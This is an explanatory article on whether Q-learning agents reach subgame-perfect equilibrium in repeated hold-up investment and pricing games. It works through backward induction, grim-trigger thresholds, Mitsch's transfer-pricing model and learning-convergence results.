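# Q-learning agents and subgame-perfect equilibrium in repeated investment and pricing games

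## Sequential games, subgame-perfect equilibrium and Q-learning

Economists usually predict a subgame-perfect equilibrium in games that unfold in stages, such as an investment followed by a negotiation over the proceeds. They usually derive it by assuming that players know the whole game, expect each other to act sensibly at every later point, and choose their first move by reasoning backwards from the last. Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1965 and, according to Econlib, shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with John Nash and John Harsanyi.

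Q-learning comes from computer science, where Christopher Watkins proposed it in 1989. A Q-learner is a program that tries actions, collects rewards and keeps a running score for each action. It starts with no knowledge of the game and has no model of the other player.

Researchers have had Q-learners play games for which economists already had a prediction. Mitsch (2023), in *The impact of surplus sharing on the outcomes of specific investments*, had them run two divisions of one company that invest and then share the profit. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had them set prices for competing firms. In both studies, many learners settled on behavior that differed from the single-round equilibrium and was often more profitable. Whether that behavior is irrational depends on what the rational prediction is, which is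 not fully settled.

### A game in stages

In an example sequential game, an investor first either pays 2 to create a gain worth 6 or stays out. If the investor pays, a partner proposes either an even split (3 each) or a greedy one (5 for the partner, 1 for the investor). The investor then accepts or refuses, and a refusal destroys the gain.

| What happens | Investor | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Investor stays out | 0 | 0 |
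| Even split, accepted | 1 | 3 |
| Greedy split, accepted | −1 | 5 |
| Any split, refused | −2 | 0 |

Backward induction starts at the last move. An investor facing a greedy offer has already spent the 2, so they accept it and end with −1 rather than refuse and end with −2. The partner foresees this and makes the greedy offer, which earns them 5 instead of 3. Before investing, the investor foresees both steps and stays out, since 0 is better than −1. Both earn nothing, although they could have shared a net gain of 4. This is a simple case of the hold-up problem, in which the investor bears the whole cost but must share the gain in later bargaining.

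The investor could threaten to refuse greedy offers. If the partner believes the threat, the partner offers the even split and the investor invests. Neither can do better by changing plans alone, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. But the threat is a bluff, because carrying it out after a greedy offer would lower the investor's payoff by 1.

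Subgame perfection rules out such bluffs. A strategy specifies an action for every point at which the player might have to move, including points that play never reaches. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, defines a subgame as what remains of the game after some sequence of moves, and a subgame-perfect equilibrium as a set of strategies in which no player can do better by switching strategies in any subgame. The bluffing equilibrium fails this test in the subgame that follows a greedy offer. Mäler, presenting Selten's Nobel prize in *Award ceremony speech*, described the threats and promises that the test excludes as "empty", because the player who makes them has no interest in carrying them out.

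The greedy offer leaves the investor 1 rather than 0. This matters because a player offered nothing can be indifferent between accepting and refusing, and then even a short game with a definite end can have more than one subgame-perfect equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, work through a similar take-it-or-leave-it game over two units of a good, where the proposer may offer nothing. That game has two subgame-perfect equilibria, one in which the proposer keeps both units and one in which each player gets one.

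Mitsch's more basic objection is that a division about to invest would have to know the structure of the game and the other division's payoffs to count on that division behaving optimally in a later negotiation. Mitsch calls assumptions of this sort "heroic". Osborne offers an interpretation that avoids them and suits learning programs. A subgame-perfect equilibrium can be read as the resting point of long experience, in which players occasionally make mistakes or experiment, so that everybody eventually sees how everybody else behaves in every subgame and nobody wants to change. On this reading, players need no theory of each other, but they do need a great deal of practice and enough experiments to reach the rare situations.

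### The same game, again and again

Now suppose the two players meet in every round, with no fixed last round. Each values a payoff one round away at δ times the same payoff today, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. A payoff of 3 in every round is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ) today.

Suppose that the investor invests as long as every past split has been even, and after one greedy offer never invests again. Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy. The partner can take 5 once and nothing afterwards, or 3 in every round. Patience decides:

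$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \delta \ge 0.4$$

A partner with a discount factor of at least 0.4 therefore keeps splitting evenly, and the investor, who earns 1 a round instead of 0, keeps investing. This time the threat is credible, because after a greedy offer both players return to the equilibrium of the single round. The investor stays out because only greedy offers will come, and the partner would make greedy offers because generosity will not bring the investments back. Neither gains by deviating alone, so the punishment is subgame-perfect.

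Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham note in *Discounted Repeated Games* that playing an equilibrium of the stage game (the game of a single round) in every round is always a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game. So when δ is 0.9, players can invest every round in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but never investing is still one too.

There are many more. If the partner could offer any share of the 6, the same trigger at δ = 0.9 would support every split that gives the investor between 2 and 5.4. The general result is the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong version. If players are patient enough, any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold that player to can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. With more than two players, the result also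 requires a technical condition on the payoffs.

Cooperation in the investment game breaks down if the players know which round is last. In that round the partner has no future gains to protect and would be greedy, so the investor stays out. The second-to-last round then has no future worth protecting either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin describe the same collapse in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players would both gain from cooperating but each does better by cheating. They add that experiments nevertheless suggest cooperation is likely when the number of rounds is large. Osborne notes that backward induction can't be used when there is no final round to start from.

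So the rational prediction depends on whether the players meet once, a known number of times, or indefinitely. Mitsch compares the learners in the simulations with the subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game played once, but they play more than a thousand rounds and can react to each other's last investment. When they invest more than this benchmark, they may have failed to find the equilibrium of the single round, or they may have found an equilibrium of the repeated game.

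### How a Q-learner learns

A Q-learner keeps a table with one row for each situation it can be in and one column for each action. Every cell holds a Q-value, the learner's running estimate of the total future reward from taking that action in that situation. After each round the learner revises one cell:

$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r_t + \delta\,\max_{a'} Q_t(s',a')\right]$$

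Here *s* is the situation in round *t*, *a* is the action the learner took, *r* is the reward it received, and *s′* is the situation that followed. The term with "max" is the highest Q-value in the row for *s′*, which is the learner's current estimate of what the future is worth from there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much new experience overwrites the old estimate, and δ is the discount factor. All other cells stay the same.

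We model the investor in the small game as a Q-learner with two actions, investing and staying out. It accepts any offer. It distinguishes whether the last round ended in an even split, a greedy split, or no investment. Its Q-table has six entries, all initially zero. We set α to 0.5, as Mitsch does, and δ to 0.9.

The last split was even. The learner invests, the partner splits evenly again, and the reward is 1. The new Q-value for "invest after an even split" is

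0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.5.

The same thing happens in the next round. Now the row for the next situation contains a 0.5, and so the update gives

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.25 + 0.725 = 0.975.

The extra 0.45 inside the bracket comes from the learner's own first estimate, which the update uses as the value of future play. A learner with δ = 0 would have reached 0.75. If the partner had been greedy in the second round, the reward would have been −1, the next row would still have held only zeros, and the cell would have fallen to 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Staying out, still at 0, would then have had the higher estimate. The update does not model why the partner behaved as it did.

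Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that under strict conditions these estimates converge to the correct values, whatever numbers the table starts with. The learner must keep trying every action in every situation, the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace, and the world must respond according to fixed probabilities. The last condition fails in a game with two learners, because each player faces another player who is also changing. Mitsch, and Calvano and colleagues, also hold the learning rate constant, which breaks the second condition. Nothing guarantees in advance that such learners will settle down, let alone on an equilibrium.

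### Exploration and memory

A learner that always picked the action with the highest Q-value would get stuck early. After the two good rounds above, the Q-value is 0.975 for "invest" and 0 for "stay out", so the learner would never learn what staying out leads to. Programmers therefore make it explore, usually with one of two rules.

Under epsilon-greedy exploration, the learner takes the action it estimates to be best with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among all actions. With ε = 0.2 and two actions, it takes the action it estimates to be best 90% of the time, because half of the random picks also land on that action. Researchers normally let ε decline over time. In Mitsch's runs it falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 1,000 rounds, while Calvano and colleagues have it decay exponentially over a far longer period.

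Boltzmann exploration makes the chance of an action depend on how good it looks:

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/T}}$$

The parameter *T* is the temperature. With Q-values of 0.975 and 0, the learner chooses the better action 52% of the time at a temperature of 10, 73% of the time at 1, and almost always at 0.1. The same temperature can produce heavy exploration in one game and hardly any in another, because its effect depends on the scale of the payoffs. If every reward is multiplied by ten, a temperature of 10 has the same effect as a temperature of 1 had before. Mitsch lowers the temperature from 50 to 10 during learning.

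The programmer's definition of a situation determines what the learner can react to. With one-period memory, a situation consists only of the actions taken in the previous round. This is enough for a strategy that works much like a grim trigger, in which the investor invests if the last split was even and otherwise stays out. One greedy offer then leads to a round without investment, and each such round leads to another. A learner without memory cannot punish, which is why Calvano and colleagues use memoryless learners as a check.

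Q-learning takes longer when agents have memory. If two firms can each choose among 15 prices, there are 225 combinations of last round's prices. With 15 possible replies to each combination, a learner's table has 3,375 cells, and the learner updates one per round. Mitsch uses fuzzy Q-learning, a variant that blends a few stored situations and actions so that investments can take any value. It can update up to four cells at a time.

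### The two jobs of the discount factor

The letter δ has two meanings here. In the theory of repeated games, it is a player's patience, and it determines which outcomes can be equilibria. In the small game, for example, the partner could sustain even splits only if δ was at least 0.4. In the update formula, δ is an algorithm setting chosen by the programmer, and it affects both how learning proceeds and the learner's objective.

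In the worked example, if even splits went on for ever, the Q-value for investing would climb towards 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and each update would close only 5% of the remaining gap. With δ = 0, the target would be 1 and each update would close half of the gap. Covering nine tenths of the distance takes 45 updates with δ = 0.9 and 4 with δ = 0. A more patient agent therefore learns more slowly, and if exploration stops too soon, it may act on estimates that are still far from their final values. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a similar effect explains an odd result in their experiments. Profits fell as they lowered the discount factor, as theory would suggest, but rose slightly again when it was close to zero.

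This complicates any comparison between "myopic" and "non-myopic" agents, Mitsch's labels for learners with low and high discount factors. Both have the same equilibrium when the game is played once, since all its payoffs arrive in a single round, but their equilibria in the repeated game differ, and so do their learning speeds. When non-myopic learners invest more than myopic ones, either difference could be responsible.

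Several kinds of evidence bear on whether Q-learners invest and charge what subgame-perfect equilibrium predicts, and why they might not. Mathematical analysis can establish where learning must lead, though mostly in simple games. Simulations of investment and pricing cover richer games, but their results may depend on the settings. Researchers can also freeze the finished strategies, switch off learning and exploration, and calculate how much either player would gain by switching to a best reply. This calculation distinguishes learners that have found an equilibrium of the repeated game from learners that are making a profitable mistake together. The remaining evidence comes from laboratory experiments with people and from real markets. It bears on whether fuzzy Q-learning resembles the way people decide, a question Mitsch leaves open.

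## What rational players invest in the hold-up game

The learners in Mitsch's simulations play a fuller version of the small investment game, in which both sides choose how much to invest. The players are two divisions of one company. The supplying division buys a raw material and turns it into an intermediate product that no outside firm sells. The buying division refines this product and sells it on an outside market. Headquarters judges each division on its own profit and lets them decide how much to invest, how much to trade and at what internal price, known as the transfer price.

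In every round, both divisions first invest at the same time, the supplier perhaps in better machinery and the buyer in marketing. They then find out what the raw material costs and what the final product will sell for, and only afterward negotiate and divide the proceeds. The investments are worth little outside this trade, and neither division can take them back if the negotiation goes badly.

Mitsch traces the hold-up problem to Eugen Schmalenbach's 1908/1909 article on transfer prices and to Oliver Williamson's work of 1979 and 1985. In Williamson's argument, as summarized by Edlin and Reichelstein (1996), trading partners are exposed to hold-up because they cannot write a contract for every possible state of the world and have to sink their investments before they know which state has come about. Mitsch starts from the model in Edlin and Reichelstein's *Specific Investment Under Negotiated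 Transfer Pricing* (1995), in which two divisions both invest before they bargain. *Specific investments under negotiated transfer pricing* (Mitsch, 2023), a sequel that adds a second buying division, refers readers to Wagner's 2008 doctoral thesis for a step-by-step solution of the one-buyer game.

### One round, solved backwards

In Mitsch's main runs the raw material costs 60 a unit and the price of the final product starts at 100, which leaves a margin of 40 before any investment. Each unit that the supplier invests takes 1 off the cost of every unit traded. Each unit that the buyer invests adds 1 to the price. Selling more pushes the price down, at a rate set by a slope parameter *b* of 12. If the divisions invest *I*<sub>S</sub> and *I*<sub>B</sub> and trade a quantity *q*, they jointly earn a contribution margin of

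$$M = (40 + I_S + I_B)\,q - 6q^2$$

The supplier receives a share Γ of this margin and the buyer receives 1 − Γ. Each division then pays ½λ*I*² for its own investment *I*, where λ is a cost parameter.

Backward induction starts with the quantity. Since each division gets a fixed share of *M*, both want *M* to be as large as possible, and they agree on

$$q = \frac{40 + I_S + I_B}{12}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad M = 6q^2$$

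Mitsch's program sets this quantity automatically, and the learners cannot refuse a split, so they choose only their investments. They therefore cannot make the empty threats that subgame perfection is meant to exclude, and the subgame-perfect equilibrium of a round is the Nash equilibrium in investments.

One more unit of investment is worth 1 on each of the *q* units traded, so it raises *M* by *q*. The supplier keeps Γ*q* of this and pays the whole extra cost, λ<sub>S</sub>*I*<sub>S</sub>. The buyer is in the same position with its own share. Each division invests until the two amounts are equal:

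$$I_S = \frac{\Gamma q}{\lambda_S}, \qquad I_B = \frac{(1-\Gamma)\,q}{\lambda_B}$$

In the main case both cost parameters are 0.5 and the divisions split the margin equally, so each invests *q*. Putting this into the quantity formula gives 12*q* = 40 + 2*q*, so *q* = 4. Each division therefore makes the second-best investment of 4, and the firm earns 88.

A single owner would count the whole gain *q* and invest *q*/λ = 2*q* in each division. Then 12*q* = 40 + 4*q*, so *q* = 5 and the first-best investment is 10 in each division. The firm's profit would be 100, giving each division 50 instead of 44. Each division stops at an investment of 4 because another unit would cost it 2 and bring it only 2, although the firm as a whole would receive 4.

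Mitsch also studies divisions with unequal costs. In the most lopsided case λ is 5/6 for the supplier and 1/6 for the buyer, and the supplier's share is 0.1.

| Case | Benchmark | Supplier invests | Buyer invests | Supplier's profit | Buyer's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs, Γ = 0.5 | Second-best | 4 | 4 | 44 | 44 | 88 |
| Equal costs, Γ = 0.5 | First-best | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
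| Unequal costs, Γ = 0.1 | Second-best | 0.74 | 33.33 | 22.63 | 113.17 | 135.80 |
| Unequal costs, Γ = 0.1 | First-best | 10 | 50 | 0 | 166.67 | 166.67 |

(Anyone checking the algebra should know that Mitsch's general formulas for first-best investment have the two cost parameters swapped in print. The numerical values are right.)

These figures assume constant prices. If prices fluctuate, expected profit rises slightly, because the divisions adjust the quantity after seeing them. A standard deviation of 10 in both markets adds 8.33 to expected profit. The investments do not change, since they depend only on the quantity the divisions expect to trade.

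How much rationality does the prediction of 4 require? Less than Mitsch's complaint about "heroic" assumptions might suggest, at least in the equal-cost case. A division's best reply there is

$$I = \frac{40 + \text{the other's investment}}{11}$$

so it hardly depends on the partner. Mitsch's learners can invest anything from 0 to 50, and across that whole range the best reply only moves from 3.6 to 8.2. A division that expects its partner to choose sensibly within that narrower range will invest between 3.97 and 4.38. Two steps of reasoning come close to the equilibrium, although they do require each division to know the other's payoffs, which Mitsch's learners never do.

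By this formula, a rational player invests 4.5 when the partner invests 10, hardly more than the 4 it invests when the partner invests 4. Investments are complements, because a larger investment by one side increases the quantity and so the other side's return, but the effect is small here. Baldenius, Reichelstein and Sahay (1999), in *Negotiated versus Cost-Based Transfer Pricing*, proved for a broader class of revenue functions that the single-round game has a unique equilibrium, in which both divisions invest less than the first-best.

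### How headquarters should divide the margin

The supplier's share Γ stands for its bargaining power, and an equal split corresponds to the standard Nash bargaining solution. In the theory, headquarters chooses Γ. It works out how much the divisions will invest at each possible share and picks the share with the highest firm profit, which is

$$\Gamma = \frac{b\lambda_B - 1}{b(\lambda_S + \lambda_B) - 2}$$

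With equal costs this is one half. In the lopsided case it is (2 − 1)/(12 − 2) = 0.1. The division with the lower investment cost gets the larger share, because the same incentive produces more investment there. An equal split in the lopsided case would cut the buyer's investment from 33.3 to 14.3 and the firm's profit from 135.8 to 115.6.

No Γ achieves the first-best, because that would require each division to receive the entire return on its investment, and the shares add up to only 1. At the best Γ, the firm still loses 12% of its possible profit in the equal-cost case and 18.5% in the unequal-cost case.

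### A contract signed before investing

Edlin and Reichelstein (1995) offered a remedy in which the divisions sign a fixed-price contract before they invest and may renegotiate it once they know the market conditions. In their model, the divisions invest efficiently even though they will probably renegotiate.

To see why with Mitsch's numbers, suppose the divisions with equal costs agree in advance to trade 5 units at a set price. If they renegotiate later, they split only the improvement over what the contract would have given them. A supplier that has lowered its unit cost keeps the full saving on the 5 contracted units and shares only the gains from any change in quantity. When it expects to trade 5 units, another unit of investment brings it 5 instead of 2.5. It invests until 0.5*I* = 5, which gives the first-best investment of 10, and so does the buyer. Neither the transfer price nor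 Γ affects this result.

Mitsch points out that the remedy relies on both divisions having the same information about costs and revenues when they bargain. Itoh and Morita (2011), in *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Threat-Point Effect*, note that it concerns investments that benefit the investor, such as a supplier's cost savings. Both investments in Mitsch's game are of this type. Itoh and Morita cite work by Che and Hausch in which contracts of this sort are worthless for investments that benefit only the partner, such as a supplier's effort to make the product suit the buyer better.

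Baldenius and colleagues leave contracts out of their model because divisions of the same firm seldom sign them. They cite a 1984 Price Waterhouse survey in which the overwhelming majority of internal transactions had no formal contract. Mitsch's learners can't sign contracts either, so any remedy for the hold-up problem has to come from repeated interaction.

### The same divisions, round after round

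The folk theorem also applies to hold-up games. Baldenius (2008) notes in a footnote in *Internal Pricing* that the hold-up problem essentially disappears when patient players repeat the transaction forever, and Itoh and Morita call this obvious when the discount factor is high enough. Itoh and Morita also cite Ronald Coase's example of A. O. Smith, an independent maker of car frames that for over half a century kept buying costly machinery tailored to a big customer like General Motors.

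The thresholds below are new calculations from the payoffs in Mitsch's game and have no published source. They treat the game as endless. Mitsch's runs stop after 1,100 rounds, but the Q-learning update contains no final round from which a learner could reason backwards.

Take the divisions with equal costs and suppose that both use a grim trigger. Each invests 10 as long as both have always done so, and after any deviation both invest 4 for ever. A division that sticks to 10 earns 50 a round. The best deviation is the reply from the formula above, 50/11 or about 4.5, which earns 56.8 once. After that the division earns 44 a round. Cooperation pays if

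$$\frac{50}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 56.8 + \frac{44\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{56.8-50}{56.8-44} \approx 0.53$$

Divisions with a discount factor of 0.9, the highest that Mitsch tests, can therefore invest the first-best amount in every round of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but divisions with a discount factor of 0 cannot.

The range in between is not all or nothing. A division that slightly exceeds its best reply gives up very little, while its partner gains noticeably, so even impatient players can support something above 4. For a common investment *x* between 4 and 10, the grim trigger works if

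$$(1-\delta)\cdot\frac{25}{22}\,(x-4) \;\le\; \delta\,(16-x)$$

The highest investment this allows is 6.2 at δ = 0.2, 8.4 at δ = 0.4 and 9.6 at δ = 0.5. Mitsch varies the discount factor in steps of 0.1, so a rational benchmark that accounted for repetition would rise gradually across most of the lower half of those settings.

These numbers are not predictions, because investing 4 in every round remains an equilibrium at every discount factor and the grim trigger is not the harshest possible punishment. A partner can instead invest nothing, which limits a division to 36.4 a round. If players could credibly threaten to do that forever, they could sustain the first-best whenever δ is at least 1/3. Below 1/3, no strategy can sustain it.

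Itoh and Morita study players who are not patient enough to rely on an informal understanding alone. In their model, a seller invests for the benefit of a buyer, who has promised to pay extra for it. If the investment lowers the price the product would sell for elsewhere, the buyer is tempted to break the promise and pay that lower price. A formal fixed-price contract reduces this temptation, so the buyer can then be willing to keep the informal promise. In some cases, the higher investment is possible only with both the contract and the promise.

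### Why patience fails in the lopsided case

With unequal costs and Γ = 0.1, the first-best investments are 10 for the supplier and 50 for the buyer. The supplier receives a tenth of the 416.7 margin and spends all of that share on its investment, so its profit is zero.

The supplier can earn more than it does under the first-best investments, whatever the buyer does. The worst case for the supplier is that the buyer invests nothing. The supplier would then invest about 0.4 and earn about 6.7, because the program still trades the efficient quantity and pays out the shares. No player accepts less than it can guarantee itself, so no equilibrium of the repeated game has the divisions making the first-best investments in every round, however patient they are.

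Patient players can do better than in a single round. If the supplier invests 3 and the buyer 40, they earn 25.0 and 125.0 instead of 22.6 and 113.2, and the firm earns 150. A grim trigger strategy sustains these investments if the discount factor is at least about 0.46. Rational divisions in this case could therefore earn well above the second-best profit of 135.8, but not 166.7.

The obstacle is the share of 0.1, which headquarters chose because it was best for divisions that play once. The table compares it with two splits that are closer to equal.

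| Supplier's share Γ | Firm's profit in the single-round equilibrium | First-best profit: supplier, buyer | Profit each can guarantee itself: supplier, buyer | Can patient players sustain the first-best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 135.8 | 0, 166.7 | 6.7, 109.1 | No |
| 0.3 | 129.4 | 83.3, 83.3 | 20.6, 71.8 | Yes, by grim trigger from δ ≈ 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 115.6 | 166.7, 0 | 35.1, 44.4 | No |

At an equal split the buyer gains nothing, since half of the margin only just covers the cost of investing 50. With a share between about 0.12 and 0.34, both divisions gain enough from the first-best to want to protect it. The formula for Γ therefore leaves out a tradeoff for headquarters. A share of 0.3 costs the firm 6.4 a round if the divisions behave as they would in a single round, but it allows an extra 30.9 if they are patient and manage to cooperate. A firm whose learning divisions do better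 with a share above 0.1 has not necessarily departed from rational play, since a higher share can also be better for rational players in a repeated game.

### Investments in steps of 5

Mitsch's learners can invest only multiples of 5 from 0 to 50, so they cannot invest 4. The rational solution also changes if players must choose from these amounts.

With equal costs, a division whose partner invests 5 earns 42.2 by investing nothing, 45.8 by investing 5 and 38.0 by investing 10. Investing 5 is the best reply to any partner investment up to 40, and the only equilibrium of the single round is for both divisions to invest 5. The firm then earns 91.7 instead of 88.

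The repeated game becomes slightly harder to cooperate in. The best deviation from 10 is now 5, which earns 56.8 as before, but the punishment is milder because the divisions fall back to 45.8 each rather than 44. The grim trigger supports investments of 10 from

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{56.77-50}{56.77-45.83} \approx 0.62$$

The in-between investments of 6 or 8, which less patient players could sustain before, are no longer available.

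In the lopsided case, the supplier invests 0 because the smallest positive investment on the menu, 5, would cost it 10.4 and bring in far less. The buyer's best reply is to invest 35, which earns only 0.1 more than investing 30. The firm makes 132.3.

Neither set of numbers fits Mitsch's learners exactly. Fuzzy Q-learning blends stored investments, so a learner can invest an amount between the steps. But it can invest 4 only by storing different investments for neighboring situations, and a learner that stores 5 for all of them will invest 5. The sensible single-round benchmark for the equal-cost case is therefore a range from 4 to 5, and a myopic learner that settles at 5 has not overcome any part of the hold-up problem.

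## Theory: learning a game that has several stages

The second-best investment in Mitsch's game is found by reasoning backwards. A Q-learner cannot do that, but experience might still lead it to the same answer. Once the player at the last stage has learned which move is best for them, the player before them starts to earn the payoffs that follow from it, and so on back to the first move. Economists have proved that this process works in a broad class of games. But in the ultimatum game, some simulated learners needed up to a million rounds to reach that answer, and others never did.

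### How values travel backwards

Jehiel and Samet (2000), in *Learning to Play Games in Extensive Form by Valuation*, studied players who keep one number for each of their moves. The players choose moves by epsilon-greedy exploration with a small, constant ε. After each round, they set the number for each move they made to its average payoff over all the rounds in which they made it. They need not know the other players' payoffs, or even how many other players there are.

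In the small investment game described earlier, the partner can offer the investor an even split or a greedy one. If ε is 0.1, each player chooses whichever of two moves looks better 95% of the time. Once everybody has learned, the averages are as follows.

| Who moves | Better move | Worse move |
|---|---|---|
| Investor, after a greedy offer | Accept: −1 | Refuse: −2 |
| Investor, after an even offer | Accept: 1 | Refuse: −2 |
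| Partner | Greedy offer: 4.75 | Even offer: 2.85 |
| Investor, at the start | Stay out: 0 | Invest: −0.96 |

Backward induction picks these moves. To see how learners come to choose them, suppose they start in the bluffing equilibrium, where the investor gets even offers by refusing greedy ones. The figures below are new calculations from the payoffs and ignore chance.

1. The partner makes a greedy offer by accident in about one round in 21, and the investor accidentally accepts one in 20 of those. After some 420 rounds the investor has accepted one. They now value accepting at −1 and refusing at −2, and accept greedy offers from then on.
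2. The partner remembers 19 refusals and one success, an average of 0.25 against 2.85 for even offers. It takes about 28 more accidental greedy offers, or 590 rounds, before greed looks better.
3. Investing still has a good average from all the even splits. The investor keeps investing at a loss for about 780 rounds before the average drops below 0.

The whole correction takes about 1,800 rounds, in a game with five possible outcomes. Mitsch's learners play 1,100.

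Jehiel and Samet proved that the correction eventually comes if the game is finite, each player sees all earlier moves, there is only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, and all players use the averaging rule with a small enough ε. Then, with probability 1, there is a time after which every player makes the equilibrium move at every point in the game, except when exploring.

The proof works by induction on the number of stages. Since exploration never stops, play reaches every subgame infinitely often. Rounds that miss a particular subgame leave its Q-values unchanged, so the rounds that reach it form a repeated game. Once play has settled in each subgame after the first move, each first move brings a nearly constant payoff on average. The move's Q-value converges to that payoff, even if the early rounds were misleading, and the first player ranks the moves correctly. The bound on ε ensures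 that later players' exploratory moves do not reverse this ranking.

The guarantee is weaker for a player who learns this way while the others play any strategy. That player is guaranteed a long-run average payoff close to what they could secure against any opponents, which for the investor is the 0 from staying out.

Averaging past payoffs also matters. In one of Jehiel and Samet's examples, a single player can take 2 at once or go on to a second choice between 10 and −10. If the player remembers only the latest payoff, one accidental choice of −10 leads them to value going on at −10 and take the 2 forever. Exploration alone does not fix this, because the player then returns to the 10 by accident as often as they leave it by accident, and so earns 10 only half of the time.

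A constant learning rate of 0.5, as in Mitsch's runs, would cause similar trouble for a player who learns directly from final payoffs, because one slip lowers the value of continuing from 10 to 0. Q-learners avoid this problem when the slip is their own, because the "max" in their update uses the value of the best next move rather than the result of the slip. The update does not protect them against other players' slips.

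### Learning without a fixed rate of exploration

Laslier and Walliser (2005), in *A reinforcement learning process in extensive form games*, proved convergence to the subgame-perfect equilibrium for a learning rule with no separate exploration. Players choose each move with a probability proportional to the total payoff it has earned them so far.

If payoffs are positive, the color for each move stays in the urn, and the probability of drawing it shrinks no faster than 1/*t* after *t* rounds. Because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … is infinite, players make every move infinitely often. At a last-stage choice, the color for the better move gradually comes to make up nearly all of the urn, so the player one stage earlier then faces nearly constant payoffs for each move.

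This can be very slow. If two moves pay 5 and 3, the total for the worse move grows as the 3/5 power of the total for the better one. To cut the worse move's share from one half to one twentieth, the better move's total has to grow more than 1,500-fold.

Pak (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning in Perfect-Information Games*, objects to a constant ε because experienced players should make fewer mistakes than beginners. Pak's players misjudge each move by a random amount that shrinks only as they gain experience with that move. This makes them try every move infinitely often, while the probability of equilibrium play tends to 1.

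Pak also simulated 1,000 random games with three players moving in turn. Players who explored 1% of the time did worse over all 2,000 rounds than players who explored 10% of the time, although they would eventually do better. Players who never explored got stuck. Players using one of Pak's rules with shrinking errors overtook those with either constant rate within 400 rounds.

Mitsch's exploration, by contrast, declines with the clock. A learner may therefore have hardly tested a rare situation by the time exploration ends.

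### Why the ultimatum game resists

In the ultimatum game, a proposer demands part of a sum and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Under backward induction, the proposer gets almost everything, just as the partner gets the greedy split in the investment game.

In *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, Roth and Erev (1995) simulated a proposer and a responder dividing 10 units. The proposer could demand any whole number from 1 to 9, and the responder chose the highest demand to accept. Both applied the proportional rule to complete strategies. In one version, a strategy was permanently removed once its probability fell below 1%. After 100,000 rounds, 9 was the most common demand in 5 of 100 runs, and 6 was the most common in 23. In a version with some experimentation and gradual forgetting, 8 was the most common in 80 of 100 runs. Roth and Erev extended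 five runs of this version to a million rounds, and all five ended at 9.

The learning goes wrong because the two sides learn at different speeds. The highest demand responders will accept varies at first, so a demand of 9 often earns nothing, while a demand of 6 succeeds more often and adds 6 to its total each time. Proposers soon prefer moderate demands. Accepting a demand of 9 adds only 1 to the total of the responder's strategy, and such demands soon become rare, so responders learn to accept them only slowly.

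A responder with a limit of 6, who would refuse a 9, earns 4 from every demand of 6, as much as one who would accept anything, so the rule keeps strengthening both strategies. After 100 accepted demands of 6, a responder's totals have grown from 10 to 410. Accepting one demand of 9 then changes the probabilities by about a quarter of a percentage point.

Some runs did not even end in a Nash equilibrium. In one, the proposer always demanded 6 and had stopped trying 8, so it never learned that the responder would very probably have accepted 8. According to the survey *Learning and Equilibrium* (2009), learning can settle on an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium when players do not observe their opponents' strategies.

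Under the same rule, first movers quickly learned subgame-perfect play in the "best shot" game, where two players contribute to a common good in turn and only the larger contribution counts. That equilibrium is also unequal, with $3.70 for the first mover and $0.42 for the second, so inequality does not explain why learners fail to reach the equilibrium elsewhere.

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) offer a better explanation in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, using reduced versions of both games. In their ultimatum game, a high offer gives each player 2. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and nothing to either if the responder refuses. The proposer therefore earns more from low offers only if more than two thirds of responders accept them. In the best-shot game, the first mover does better by contributing little once about 11% of second movers would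 make up for it. Second movers therefore have to learn far less in the best-shot game before the first mover's equilibrium choice becomes profitable.

Their model has large populations of proposers and responders, in which strategies that earn more than average spread. Some members misread the game and choose at random, a fraction *e*<sub>P</sub> of proposers and *e*<sub>R</sub> of responders. Suppose nearly all proposers make high offers, and a share *y* of responders would accept a low one. Errors create low offers and learning removes them, which leaves a small steady share of

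$$\frac{e_P}{2(2-3y)}$$

These few low offers teach responders to accept. Responders' own errors pull *y* back towards one half. The two forces balance if

$$\frac{e_R}{e_P} = \frac{y(1-y)}{(2-3y)(2y-1)}$$

For *y* between ½ and ⅔, the right-hand side is at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. If responders err less than 5.8 times as often as proposers, there is no such balance and play ends in the subgame-perfect equilibrium. If they err ten times as often, there is a stable balance with about 53% of responders willing to accept. A low offer then earns about 1.6 on average, while a high offer earns 2, so proposers keep making high offers.

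Gale and colleagues expect responders to make more errors when offers are low, because they have little at stake. When they built this into simulations with a pie of 40, proposers ended up offering 9 at all 16 parameter settings they report. They caution against reading much into this number, because it depends on what confused players do. The reduced game is also sensitive to its payoffs. If an accepted low offer gave the proposer 5 instead of 3, making one would be worthwhile even if half of responders refused, and play would settle on the subgame-perfect equilibrium at any error rates.

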